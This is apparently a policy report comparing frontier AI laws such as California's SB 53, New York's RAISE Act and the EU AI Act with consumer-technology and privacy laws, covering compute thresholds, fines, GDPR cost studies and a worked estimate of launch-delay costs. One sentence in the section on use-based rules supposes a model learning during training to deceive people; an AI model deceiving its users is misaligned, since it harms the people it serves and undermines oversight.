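| AI Act, systemic-risk duties (in force) | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | A dozen or more companies |
| Digital Services Act, strictest duties (in force) | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | About 25 services |
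| COPPA (in force) | Services aimed at under-13s, or that knowingly collect their data | About 6,000 operators |
| GDPR (in force) | Nearly anyone who handles personal data of people in the EU | Millions of organisations |

The counts for the AI laws are the least certain, because developers seldom publish their training compute. The figures for the state laws are based on a 2025 estimate that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems. For the AI Act, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and there must be many more now.

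### Models, uses or companies?

A legislature can apply a rule to models with certain properties, to certain uses of AI, or to certain companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for applying rules to companies. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

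They think rules about uses cover much more than they appear to. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or health care. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. Rules about uses also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little about it and may be the victims.

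Rules about models depend on a proxy, usually training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this proxy is getting worse. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. Counting the operations is also difficult. A statute would have to specify, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data.

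A legislature could refer to dangerous abilities directly, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified hacking benchmark. But if a developer takes on new duties whenever it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one.

Their sample statute would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The leading companies change less often than their models, and a company-based law can also address dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems, a rival stealing an unpublished training method, or hundreds of small models working together. Their paper compares AI developers with banks, where a failure in one department can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it shipped.

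The risk that companies could evade the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries is minor. Courts and regulators have dealt with the same tactic in banking and labour law, and SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together.

The strongest objection to a $1 billion spending test is that it would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model, such as a firm with a $50 million budget whose model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but believe company-based rules would still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread. They admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. The objection is persuasive for biological weapons, but it is a weaker argument for compute thresholds, because a cheap, efficient model could fall below those too.

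Spending thresholds also need updating. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023, but would now be about a fortieth of the company's annual spending rate. Part of that money pays for serving customers, so the comparison with research spending is rough. Still, checking spending in a company's accounts is easier for a regulator than reconstructing a training run.

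SB 53 combines regulation of companies with regulation of models. Whether a company has the full duties depends on its revenue and its models' compute. Some of those duties concern the whole company, such as how it governs itself, but most apply only to models above the compute threshold.

### The 10^26 line is ageing

Critics of an earlier California bill with the same compute threshold mostly feared that it would cover too much as computing became cheaper. Anthropic's models have shown that the threshold can also cover too little. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published details of its training in December 2026 (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new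 performance records.

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a figure for the original run alone might have been misleading. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. The thread also quotes the post's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

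Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. One model above the threshold is enough to qualify, and the law has no provision for this status lapsing. Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect, so it evidently expected to be covered.

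The disclosure matters more for individual models. A developer has to publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its safety framework and its summaries of the risks from internal use have to cover only its frontier models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report serious incidents caused by models below the frontier threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would therefore fall outside these duties, even though their developer is covered.

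The whistleblower provisions are broader. They protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models, however much compute was used to train it.

Coverage also depends on how a developer builds one model from another. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train. If the developer adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of training in coding and 1.5 × 10^25 in science to the same model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers it. If the developer instead makes separate coding and science models from that base, each has used 9.5 × 10^25 and the law covers neither, although the total computation is the same.

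SB 53 is less clear about distillation, or training one model on another's answers, because it does not specify whether the computation used to produce those answers counts towards the new model's total. The AI Act's preamble does count the computation used to generate artificial training data.

A fixed compute threshold will keep covering the largest models but miss more and more of the efficient ones. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, so the largest models are moving further above the threshold. Meanwhile, developers need less compute to reach any given ability. If an ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a model with that ability will need 10^26 operations after one year and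 a third of that after two.

Every law that uses the figure, including the RAISE Act, has this weakness, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would have it too. The AI Act can cover models trained with less computation. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is well below California's threshold but is four times Europe's, and the Commission can also designate models below the European threshold.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions, though the legislature would have to pass any change. The department has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Compute is often hard for outsiders to check. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database that Our World in Data used have no compute figure,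 including many of the newest leading models.

Lowering the training-compute threshold to 10^25 operations would be a simple fix. The $500 million revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heavier duties, though more of them would have to publish short reports. Another option is to apply the duties to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases. This would remove most disputes about how to count compute, but it would also cover some trivial models.

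Replacing compute with another technical measure may not help much. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed voluntary limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A legal threshold based on loss would have treated all three alike.

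State officials want to go beyond new definitions. In November 2026 they recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

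### Fines for a $50 billion company

The three European laws cap fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue, while the American laws set a fixed sum for each violation. The difference is very large for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

| Law and status | Maximum fine | For this company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (in force) | 6% of revenue | $3 billion | 6% |
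| GDPR (in force) | 4% of revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher | $2 billion | 4% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million or $3 million | 0.002% or 0.006% |
| SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |

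The company earns $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, in about ten and a half minutes. To match the highest fine under the AI Act, California would have to prove 1,500 violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each. The Digital Services Act also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue to make a company comply. For this company, that is about $6.8 million a day, nearly seven times SB 53's maximum for an entire violation.

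The fixed sums matter more to smaller companies. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, a hundred times the share that the larger company would pay. The version of RAISE that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but negotiations with the governor reduced them.

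A fixed penalty per violation can still add up to a large total when there are many violations. COPPA's maximum is about $53,000 per violation, but each child whose data a company collects can count as a separate violation. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $275 million over alleged COPPA violations. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, after the FTC accused it of violating a privacy order.

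Violations of SB 53 include omitting a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow a commitment in a safety framework. A developer might commit a few of these in a year, or perhaps dozens, but thousands seems unlikely unless a court counted each day or each user as a separate violation. The law doesn't explain how to count violations.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was only about 1% of Meta's revenue. Even at that rate, the company in the example would pay around $500 million.

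### Narrow laws, early duties

The AI Act imposes duties earlier than the Digital Services Act, but its maximum fine is half as large. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so this duty can apply before training ends. A platform takes on the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act only after it has attracted 45 million users and the Commission has designated it.

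SB 53 fits this pattern less well, because it is mild on timing and intrusion as well as scope and fines. It requires more paperwork from each company than COPPA, but violating COPPA can cost a company far more.

The American proposals differ most from earlier consumer technology laws. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be an earlier and more intrusive check than anything in COPPA or the GDPR, but only a few companies would have them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing federal testing. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the minimum fine would total $365 million over a year, or 0.7% of revenue. The company could probably afford that, so the bill's ban on releasing the untested model would matter more.

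## What have earlier digital laws cost, and what would frontier AI rules cost?

Companies that obey a law avoid fines but still pay to comply. Economists have studied the cost of the GDPR more closely than that of any other digital law. Their more reliable estimates are modest for established companies and more worrying for start-ups. The American frontier AI laws exempt most start-ups from their heavier duties. Hardly anyone has published an estimate for frontier AI rules, but simple arithmetic suggests that delaying a launch by a month could cost a large developer several times as much as a sizeable compliance department.

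### Did the GDPR remove a third of Android apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of apps available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about 32% by the end of 2018. The GDPR took effect during that decline, in May 2018. The rate at which new apps appeared dropped by 47.2%.

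The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, which suggests that users lost apps they would have used. Developers apparently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches prevents successful ones too. Janßen and colleagues put this into an economic model and estimated that the GDPR would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

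The study by Janßen and colleagues is weakest on cause. The GDPR also covers foreign apps with users in the EU, so the researchers had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on the timing of the changes.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, offer another explanation for the disappearances. Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time, on a larger scale than ever before in the store's ten years. On a single day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, much as it had before. If the GDPR had caused the disappearances, Apple's losses should have risen too.

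That reply is convincing about the apps that left, but less so about the drop in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a purge by Google can't explain. But the app market might have been maturing, and launches in both stores had begun to fall before the law took effect.

In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, about one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey is a rough check, since it missed developers who had given up altogether and may therefore understate the effect. Still, the answers are much more consistent with the law removing some apps and deterring others than with it removing a third of the apps in the store.

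### Less data, slightly higher costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a proper comparison group. It uses a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison implied they would have without the law.

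Demirer and colleagues estimated that firms cut back as much as they would have if the price of data had risen by 22% on average, and by 28% for software firms. Total production costs rose far less, by 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data accounts for only 23% of what a firm spends on data and computing together, and that spending is a small part of most firms' costs. A software firm with annual production costs of €100 million would therefore pay about €600,000 more a year. Across the industries they studied, the increase came to €18.1 billion a year.

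Of the GDPR studies, this one has the strongest evidence of causation, because any other cause would have had to make European and American firms diverge at the same time. The results changed little when Demirer and colleagues accounted for differences in cloud prices and for firms that had moved their data to other providers.

The study, however, leaves out multinational companies, the firms most like a frontier developer, and one-off costs such as redesigning a product. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject because it sells cloud storage, though the findings don't especially favour the industry. Reducing data storage was also partly an aim of the law, which requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, so some of the 26% reduction benefits people who would rather companies deleted their records.

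### Profits and start-up funding

Company accounts show a small and possibly temporary effect from the GDPR. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) examined data from 2011 to 2020 on 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU. For each country and industry, they calculated the share of output that went to European consumers, then checked whether companies in the more exposed industries did worse once the GDPR applied. Profits fell by 2.1% among more exposed technology companies, but sales did not change, which suggests that the companies were paying for compliance and had not lost customers.

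Frey and Presidente found no statistically significant effect on profits across all industries together. They estimated that profits fell by 1.2%, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 5%, so this is weak evidence that there was no effect.

The effect on technology companies was no longer significant from 2019. Companies' one-off expenses had risen while their ordinary operating expenses had not, which is consistent with much of the cost coming from preparation. But there were fewer data for 2019 than for earlier years, and almost none for 2020, so the loss of significance could be partly due to a lack of evidence.

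Frey and Presidente do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall in profits. They measured exposure by industry rather than by company, and other European shocks could have hit the same industries. The bank Citi funded the work. An earlier version, summarised in *The GDPR effect*, gave much larger average losses of 8% of profits and 2% of sales. People still quote those figures, but the journal article has superseded them.

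Start-ups seem to have suffered more. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture investment from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of European venture deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). The fall was about 30% for ventures up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied more on data.

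A fall relative to the United States can exaggerate what Europe lost. If each had 100 deals and investors moved ten from Europe to the United States, Europe would lose 10% of its deals but end up 18% below the American total (90 against 110). The researchers found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so such moves are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Data-related ventures fared worst, which also points to the GDPR as a cause.

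*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated investors by location. Deals in Europe led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but this was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join a deal led by a European investor, who presumably understood the new law better. Some of the damage may therefore have come from uncertainty, which should shrink as courts and regulators explain what a law means. Two of the four researchers received support from Data Catalyst, an organisation that works on data policy.

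The result about young ventures matters most for frontier AI. A company like OpenAI or Google could absorb a 2% fall in profits, but a law that deterred investors from funding new developers would leave the established ones with less competition. The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since investors fund a start-up in the hope that it will become large.

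### What did users get in return?

None of these studies measures the value of privacy, as Demirer and colleagues and Frey and Presidente acknowledge, so the studies can show what the GDPR cost but not whether its benefits justified that cost.

*Cybersecurity* (2025), by France's data protection regulator, CNIL, estimates the benefit of a single GDPR duty, the requirement to tell people about serious data breaches. Earlier research had found that such notices reduce identity theft by 2.5% to 6.1%. CNIL applies that range to the cost of identity theft and estimates that the GDPR has prevented €585 million to €1.4 billion in losses in the EU since 2018. It calculates that companies received 82% of this benefit.

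Even the higher figure averages €200 million a year over about seven years, roughly a ninetieth of the €18.1 billion annual cost that Demirer and colleagues calculated. But the comparison is uneven, because CNIL counted one kind of crime and one duty, while the cost figure covers every duty that made data more expensive. CNIL also enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in presenting the law favorably.

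GDPR seems to have done little to reduce online tracking. Kollnig and others found in *Before and after GDPR* (2021) that the average Android app sent data to about as many tracking companies in 2020 as in 2017. They blamed poor enforcement. If they are right, many developers also avoided much of the cost of complying, which is another reason to doubt that the law drove a third of apps out of the store.

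### California's $55 billion

Official estimates can mislead too, particularly once other people quote them. The best-known American figure is $55 billion, for initial compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives Californians rights over their personal data and took effect in January 2020. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues calculated it in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2019) for the state's attorney general, who was about to write regulations under the Act.

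Roland-Holst and colleagues began with a survey by TrustArc, a company that sells privacy services, which asked businesses with more than 500 employees what they expected to spend on compliance. From the answers, they assumed an initial cost of $2 million for businesses of that size, $450,000 for those with 100 to 500 employees, $100,000 for those with 20 to 100, and $50,000 for smaller ones. They then assumed that 75% of all Californian businesses would have to comply.

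Nearly 99% of Californian businesses have fewer than 500 employees, so the survey left out almost all of the companies in the total. The coverage assumption also looks far too high. The Act applied to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or made half their revenue from selling data. Few hairdressers or small restaurants meet any of those tests. If 25% of businesses had to comply, with the same mix of sizes, the total would be about $18 billion.

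Roland-Holst and colleagues described the $55 billion figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and an upper bound. They estimated that the regulations they were assessing would cost between $467 million and $16.5 billion over ten years. TechNet, an industry association, nevertheless put the $55 billion at the top of its excerpts from the study when it warned about the law's costs.

California's newer privacy rules, which include the yearly cybersecurity audits, show how much drafting affects cost. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, published comments in which opponents objected that the official first-year estimate of $3.5 billion was too low because it covered little beyond wages and contractors. The audits accounted for $2.1 billion of that estimate. The privacy agency then narrowed the rules, and its ten-year estimate fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, according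 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

The agency's estimate of the benefits is harder to believe. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected businesses to gain almost $19 billion a year on average from less cybercrime, and said it could not reliably estimate the benefit to consumers. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that by the time the agency adopted the narrower rules, the claimed benefit had reached $282 billion over ten years. That is about 58 times the cost. If audits saved businesses nearly that much, most would presumably have bought them already. An agency that wants to adopt a rule has as much incentive to overestimate its benefits as a chamber of commerce has to overestimate its costs.

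### Fees, audits and a large privacy department

Estimates of the GDPR's cost to a single company differ by a factor of thousands. Roland-Holst and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2012 forecast of about €5,700 a year for an average business. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. The Commission was promoting its own proposal, and one of the surveys came from Accenture, a consultancy that sells compliance advice. The figures also cover different kinds of companies, because surveys about privacy budgets mostly reach companies large enough to have such budgets.

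Fees are easier to measure. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual profit. A company with an annual profit of $10 billion would pay at most $5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. The Commission collected about €45 million for 2023. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees and won on procedural grounds in September 2025.

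Platforms don't usually publish what they pay for the yearly audits under the Act. Before the Act became law, the Commission estimated that each audit would cost between €55,000 and €545,000. The real prices may well be higher, because the Commission had an interest in a low figure and its later auditing rules require a good deal of testing.

The UK government's 2022 impact assessment estimated that the Online Safety Act would cost businesses about £250 million a year, mostly for moderating content. The government expected the law to cover around 25,000 platforms, which works out to an average of about £10,000 each per year. An individual company's costs could be far from that average, since a video platform with millions of users needs thousands of moderators and a hobbyists' forum may need one volunteer. Here too, a government was estimating the cost of its own bill, although an independent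 committee reviewed the calculation.

Meta has reported the largest figure of any single company. In January 2025 it said that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme since 2019, when it settled with the FTC. That is more than the $5 billion fine in that settlement, and about 1.2% of Meta's revenue from 2019 to 2024.

Companies that oppose a law usually want its cost to look high, but Meta quoted a large sum to persuade regulators and users that it had changed. The $8 billion probably includes engineering that Meta would have done anyway, and it covers privacy law worldwide as well as the FTC's order. The figure is best treated as a rough ceiling on what one very large company has spent to satisfy privacy regulators.

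### The 17% figure for the EU AI Act

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of AI regulation comes from a 2021 study of the proposed AI Act, and it does not concern frontier models. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, did the study with two consultancies for the European Commission. They took an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of the work the proposal would require if the system were "high-risk", for example because employers would use it to choose job applicants. That work would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost.

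The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, applied the 17% to all European spending on AI and concluded that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the original study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only when a company did none of the required work already. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. If the share were 10%, the average cost across all AI development would be at most 1.7%.

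The 17% figure also makes no sense for a frontier model. Most of the €29,000 went to tasks such as writing documentation and testing accuracy, whose cost doesn't rise in proportion to the size of a training run. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, enough to pay more than 400 specialists $400,000 each for a year.

The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after the Commission had finished its impact assessment, so the official cost estimate doesn't cover the part of the Act that frontier developers care about most. The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for those rules, estimated in 2023 that they would cost developers of the largest models roughly 1% of development costs or less. That is plausible because testing costs much less than training, but the organisation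 wanted the rules to pass and based its estimate on a draft.

### Nobody has priced the American laws properly

There appears to be no official estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 will cost a developer. California's legislative appropriations committees look mainly at what a bill would cost the state. The state requires a full economic assessment, like the one for the privacy law, only when an agency writes regulations with an economic impact of more than $50 million a year. Five to ten companies face the main duties under SB 53, so regulations under it would have to cost each of them at least $5 million to $10 million a year to require an assessment.

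The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a federal bill's cost to private companies only after a committee has approved it, and no committee had approved the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act by early December 2026.

One unofficial estimate for New York comes from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation. In 2025 he asked several language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the work the RAISE bill would create. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or about $200,000 to $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

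Chatbots' guesses are a weak basis for policy, and these mostly covered paperwork. Like the Standard Cost Model, they largely leave out the expensive parts of a safety programme. But the main developers already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them to do so may add little cost. Illinois's audits will probably add more than either of the other two state laws, but the price is unknown because no frontier developer has yet bought one under the Act.

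### A worked example: a month's delay for Anthropic

In the absence of good estimates, it helps to put compliance and delay into the same units and see which is larger. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The calculation below rests on six assumptions, all of them debatable:

- Revenue continues at the same rate, which makes $68 billion a year or about $186 million a day.
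- Compliance costs $50 million a year. That would pay for 100 staff at $400,000 each and leave $10 million for auditors and outside testers.
- The government makes the company wait 30 days to launch one major model each year.
- During the wait, the company keeps selling its older models and earns 10% less revenue than it would have with the new one.
- Half of the missing revenue would have been profit, after the cost of running the model for customers.
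- The missing revenue never comes back.

The compliance budget is 0.07% of annual revenue. The delay costs 30 × $186 million × 10% × 50%, or about $280 million, which is 0.41% of annual revenue and between five and six times the compliance budget. A delay of just over five days would cost as much as the compliance department does in a year.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, so the next table changes them one at a time.

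| Change to the assumptions | Compliance | Delay | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $280 million | Delay |
| Wait of 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | $50 million | $121 million | Delay |
| Four delayed launches a year | $50 million | $1.1 billion | Delay |
| Revenue 2% lower during the wait | $50 million | $56 million | Nearly equal |
| Revenue 1% lower during the wait | $50 million | $28 million | Compliance |
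| Compliance at 1.2% of revenue, Meta's rate for privacy | About $800 million | $280 million | Compliance |
| No waiting period, as under the state laws | $50 million | None | Compliance |

The most important assumption is how much revenue the company would lose during the wait, and it is also the one outsiders know least about. The loss would be small if most customers were happy with the existing model, but large if a rival released a better one in the same month. Some customers might also leave permanently. If their departure reduced revenue by 1% for a year, the company would forgo another $340 million of profit, more than it lost during the wait.

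The delay could also cost nothing. A developer loses no sales if it would have spent those 30 days on its own safety tests anyway and government testers work alongside it. When customers do switch to a competitor during the wait, the economy loses less than the developer does, because the competitor gains much of what the developer loses.

Under the original assumptions, compliance and delay together would cost about 0.5% of revenue, close to the 0.6% increase in production costs that Demirer and colleagues found for software firms under the GDPR, although revenue and production costs are different bases. Even a licence with a month's wait would be affordable for a company of Anthropic's size, as long as the authority answered on time. But China's freezes on new video games lasted eight or nine months, and a nine-month wait would cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion at the same daily rate.

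The state laws require no waiting period, so they impose only compliance costs. Critics who expect frontier AI regulation to be ruinously expensive need to show that it will cause delay, so their argument applies much more to licensing and the government's testing programme than to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The same rules for a smaller developer

Suppose a developer has $600 million in annual revenue, just enough to face the main duties in California and New York, and spends $10 million a year on compliance. It would need fewer staff than Anthropic, but more than a 113th of Anthropic's compliance budget, even though it has a 113th of the revenue, because a test for biological weapons knowledge costs about the same for any developer.

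Compliance now costs 1.7% of revenue, more than 20 times Anthropic's share. If the other assumptions stay the same, a 30-day delay costs $2.5 million, which is again 0.41% of revenue and a quarter of this company's compliance budget.

The reversal happens because the cost of delay rises in proportion to revenue, while much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In general, delay costs more than compliance when

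annual revenue > (compliance budget × 365) ÷ (days of delay × share of revenue lost × profit margin).

With the other assumptions unchanged, the crossover is at about $2.4 billion in revenue for a budget of $10 million and about $12 billion for a budget of $50 million.

But a small developer probably depends more on its newest model. If it lost 80% of its revenue during the wait because its old model had become uncompetitive, the delay would cost about $20 million, or 3.3% of annual revenue, which is again more than compliance would cost. For this company, the two costs are equal when the loss is about 40%. If compliance cost only $1 million a year, enough for paperwork but not for much outside testing, it would cost less than half as much as the original 30-day delay.

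A start-up with no product on sale has no revenue to lose, so the cost of a delay is better measured by what the company spends while it waits. If it spends $40 million a month on salaries and rented computers, a 30-day wait uses another $40 million of its investors' money. That is four times the assumed compliance budget, though the staff could spend part of the month on the next model. The state laws would impose few requirements on such a company, but a licence based only on training compute would make it wait as long as Anthropic.

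A subsidy for testing would do nothing about that wait. A short, binding deadline would be worth more to the company.

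## Is consumer technology the right yardstick?

Under the worked example's assumptions, a month's delay would cost Anthropic about $280 million. Whether that is too much depends on what the delay prevents, which can't be determined from the law on phones and social networks.

### Stricter or too strict?

A bill can be stricter than any law on consumer technology without being too strict. A critic who calls it too strict on that basis also has to argue that frontier models should face roughly the same rules as phones and apps, either because they are about as dangerous or because tougher rules would do more harm than good.

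Supporters skip a step too. Sandwich shops face tougher inspections than AI developers do, but that shows a gap in the law only if inspecting a model would work about as well as inspecting a kitchen. Nobody can yet examine a model as directly as an inspector can check a kitchen for rats.

A more direct approach is to weigh the cost of a rule against the harm it prevents. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with losses of more than $240 billion. If a misused AI model could do that much damage, a $280 million review would have to cut the chance of disaster by more than about 0.12 percentage points, or 1 in 860, to be worthwhile. If the delay from the review also cost customers $5 billion in lost benefits, it would have to cut the chance by about 2.2 percentage points.

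Whether an AI review is justified depends on the chance of a disaster and how much the review would reduce it, not on how the law treats phones. Nobody knows either figure, so people compare AI with familiar products instead. Each comparison includes an assumption about how dangerous AI is.

### Medicines and aircraft

People who want stricter rules usually compare AI with medicines, aviation, nuclear power or banking.

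In Britain, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator authorises it. *New rules?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study of several British regulators (Davies and Smakman, 2024), reports that the company usually runs at least three phases of trials over several years, starting with a few healthy volunteers and ending with large numbers of patients. It must show results on agreed measures, such as how long cancer patients survive. Regulators publish guidance on which measures count, so companies can't invent their own.

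American drug approval grew out of a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid version of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to object. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the FDA's reviewers now have six to ten months to decide on a new drug. By comparison, the FDA reviewed Apple's first ECG app in 28 days.

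The manufacturer of a new type of airliner agrees on a set of tests with the Federal Aviation Administration, then carries them out on the ground and in the air. The agency checks the results against its safety rules. It can also ground aircraft it has already approved, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024.

*Certified Safe* bases its licensing scheme for AI mainly on this process, because aircraft and frontier models go through similar stages. Engineers draw up a design, spend a great deal of money building it, and then have something they can test. It also cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which as of 2024 had seen only two deaths since 2010. In January 2025 a collision over Washington killed 67 people, though the record is still very good for an industry with more than ten million flights a year.

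Aviation also shows that industries don't always resist strict rules. As Brundage and colleagues recount, industry leaders championed the first federal aviation law, in 1926, because they thought the business could not reach its potential until the government made flying safer. AI developers need that kind of help less, since more than a billion people already use AI without it.

### Nuclear plants, banks and resident inspectors

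The operator of a nuclear power plant needs a licence and must make the case in advance that the plant is safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, describes proposals to apply the same principle to AI by requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing such requirements gradually. Developers would first tell the government about large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually wait for permission, as companies already do before launching a rocket.

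The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every site with an operating power plant. The operator has to give them an office, and its staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission reassigns inspectors after seven years at most, so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. These inspectors are a closer precedent for the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act than anything in platform law.

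Ordinary industries have resident inspectors too. American slaughterhouses generally can't operate without a government inspector present, so the ham in Tegmark's sandwich probably came from a plant that had one.

Banks need permission to operate, and in Britain their senior staff must pass a "fit and proper" test of their honesty, competence and finances. Regulators can fine those managers personally for misconduct. The Bank of England also runs yearly stress tests to work out whether the largest banks would survive a severe economic crisis.

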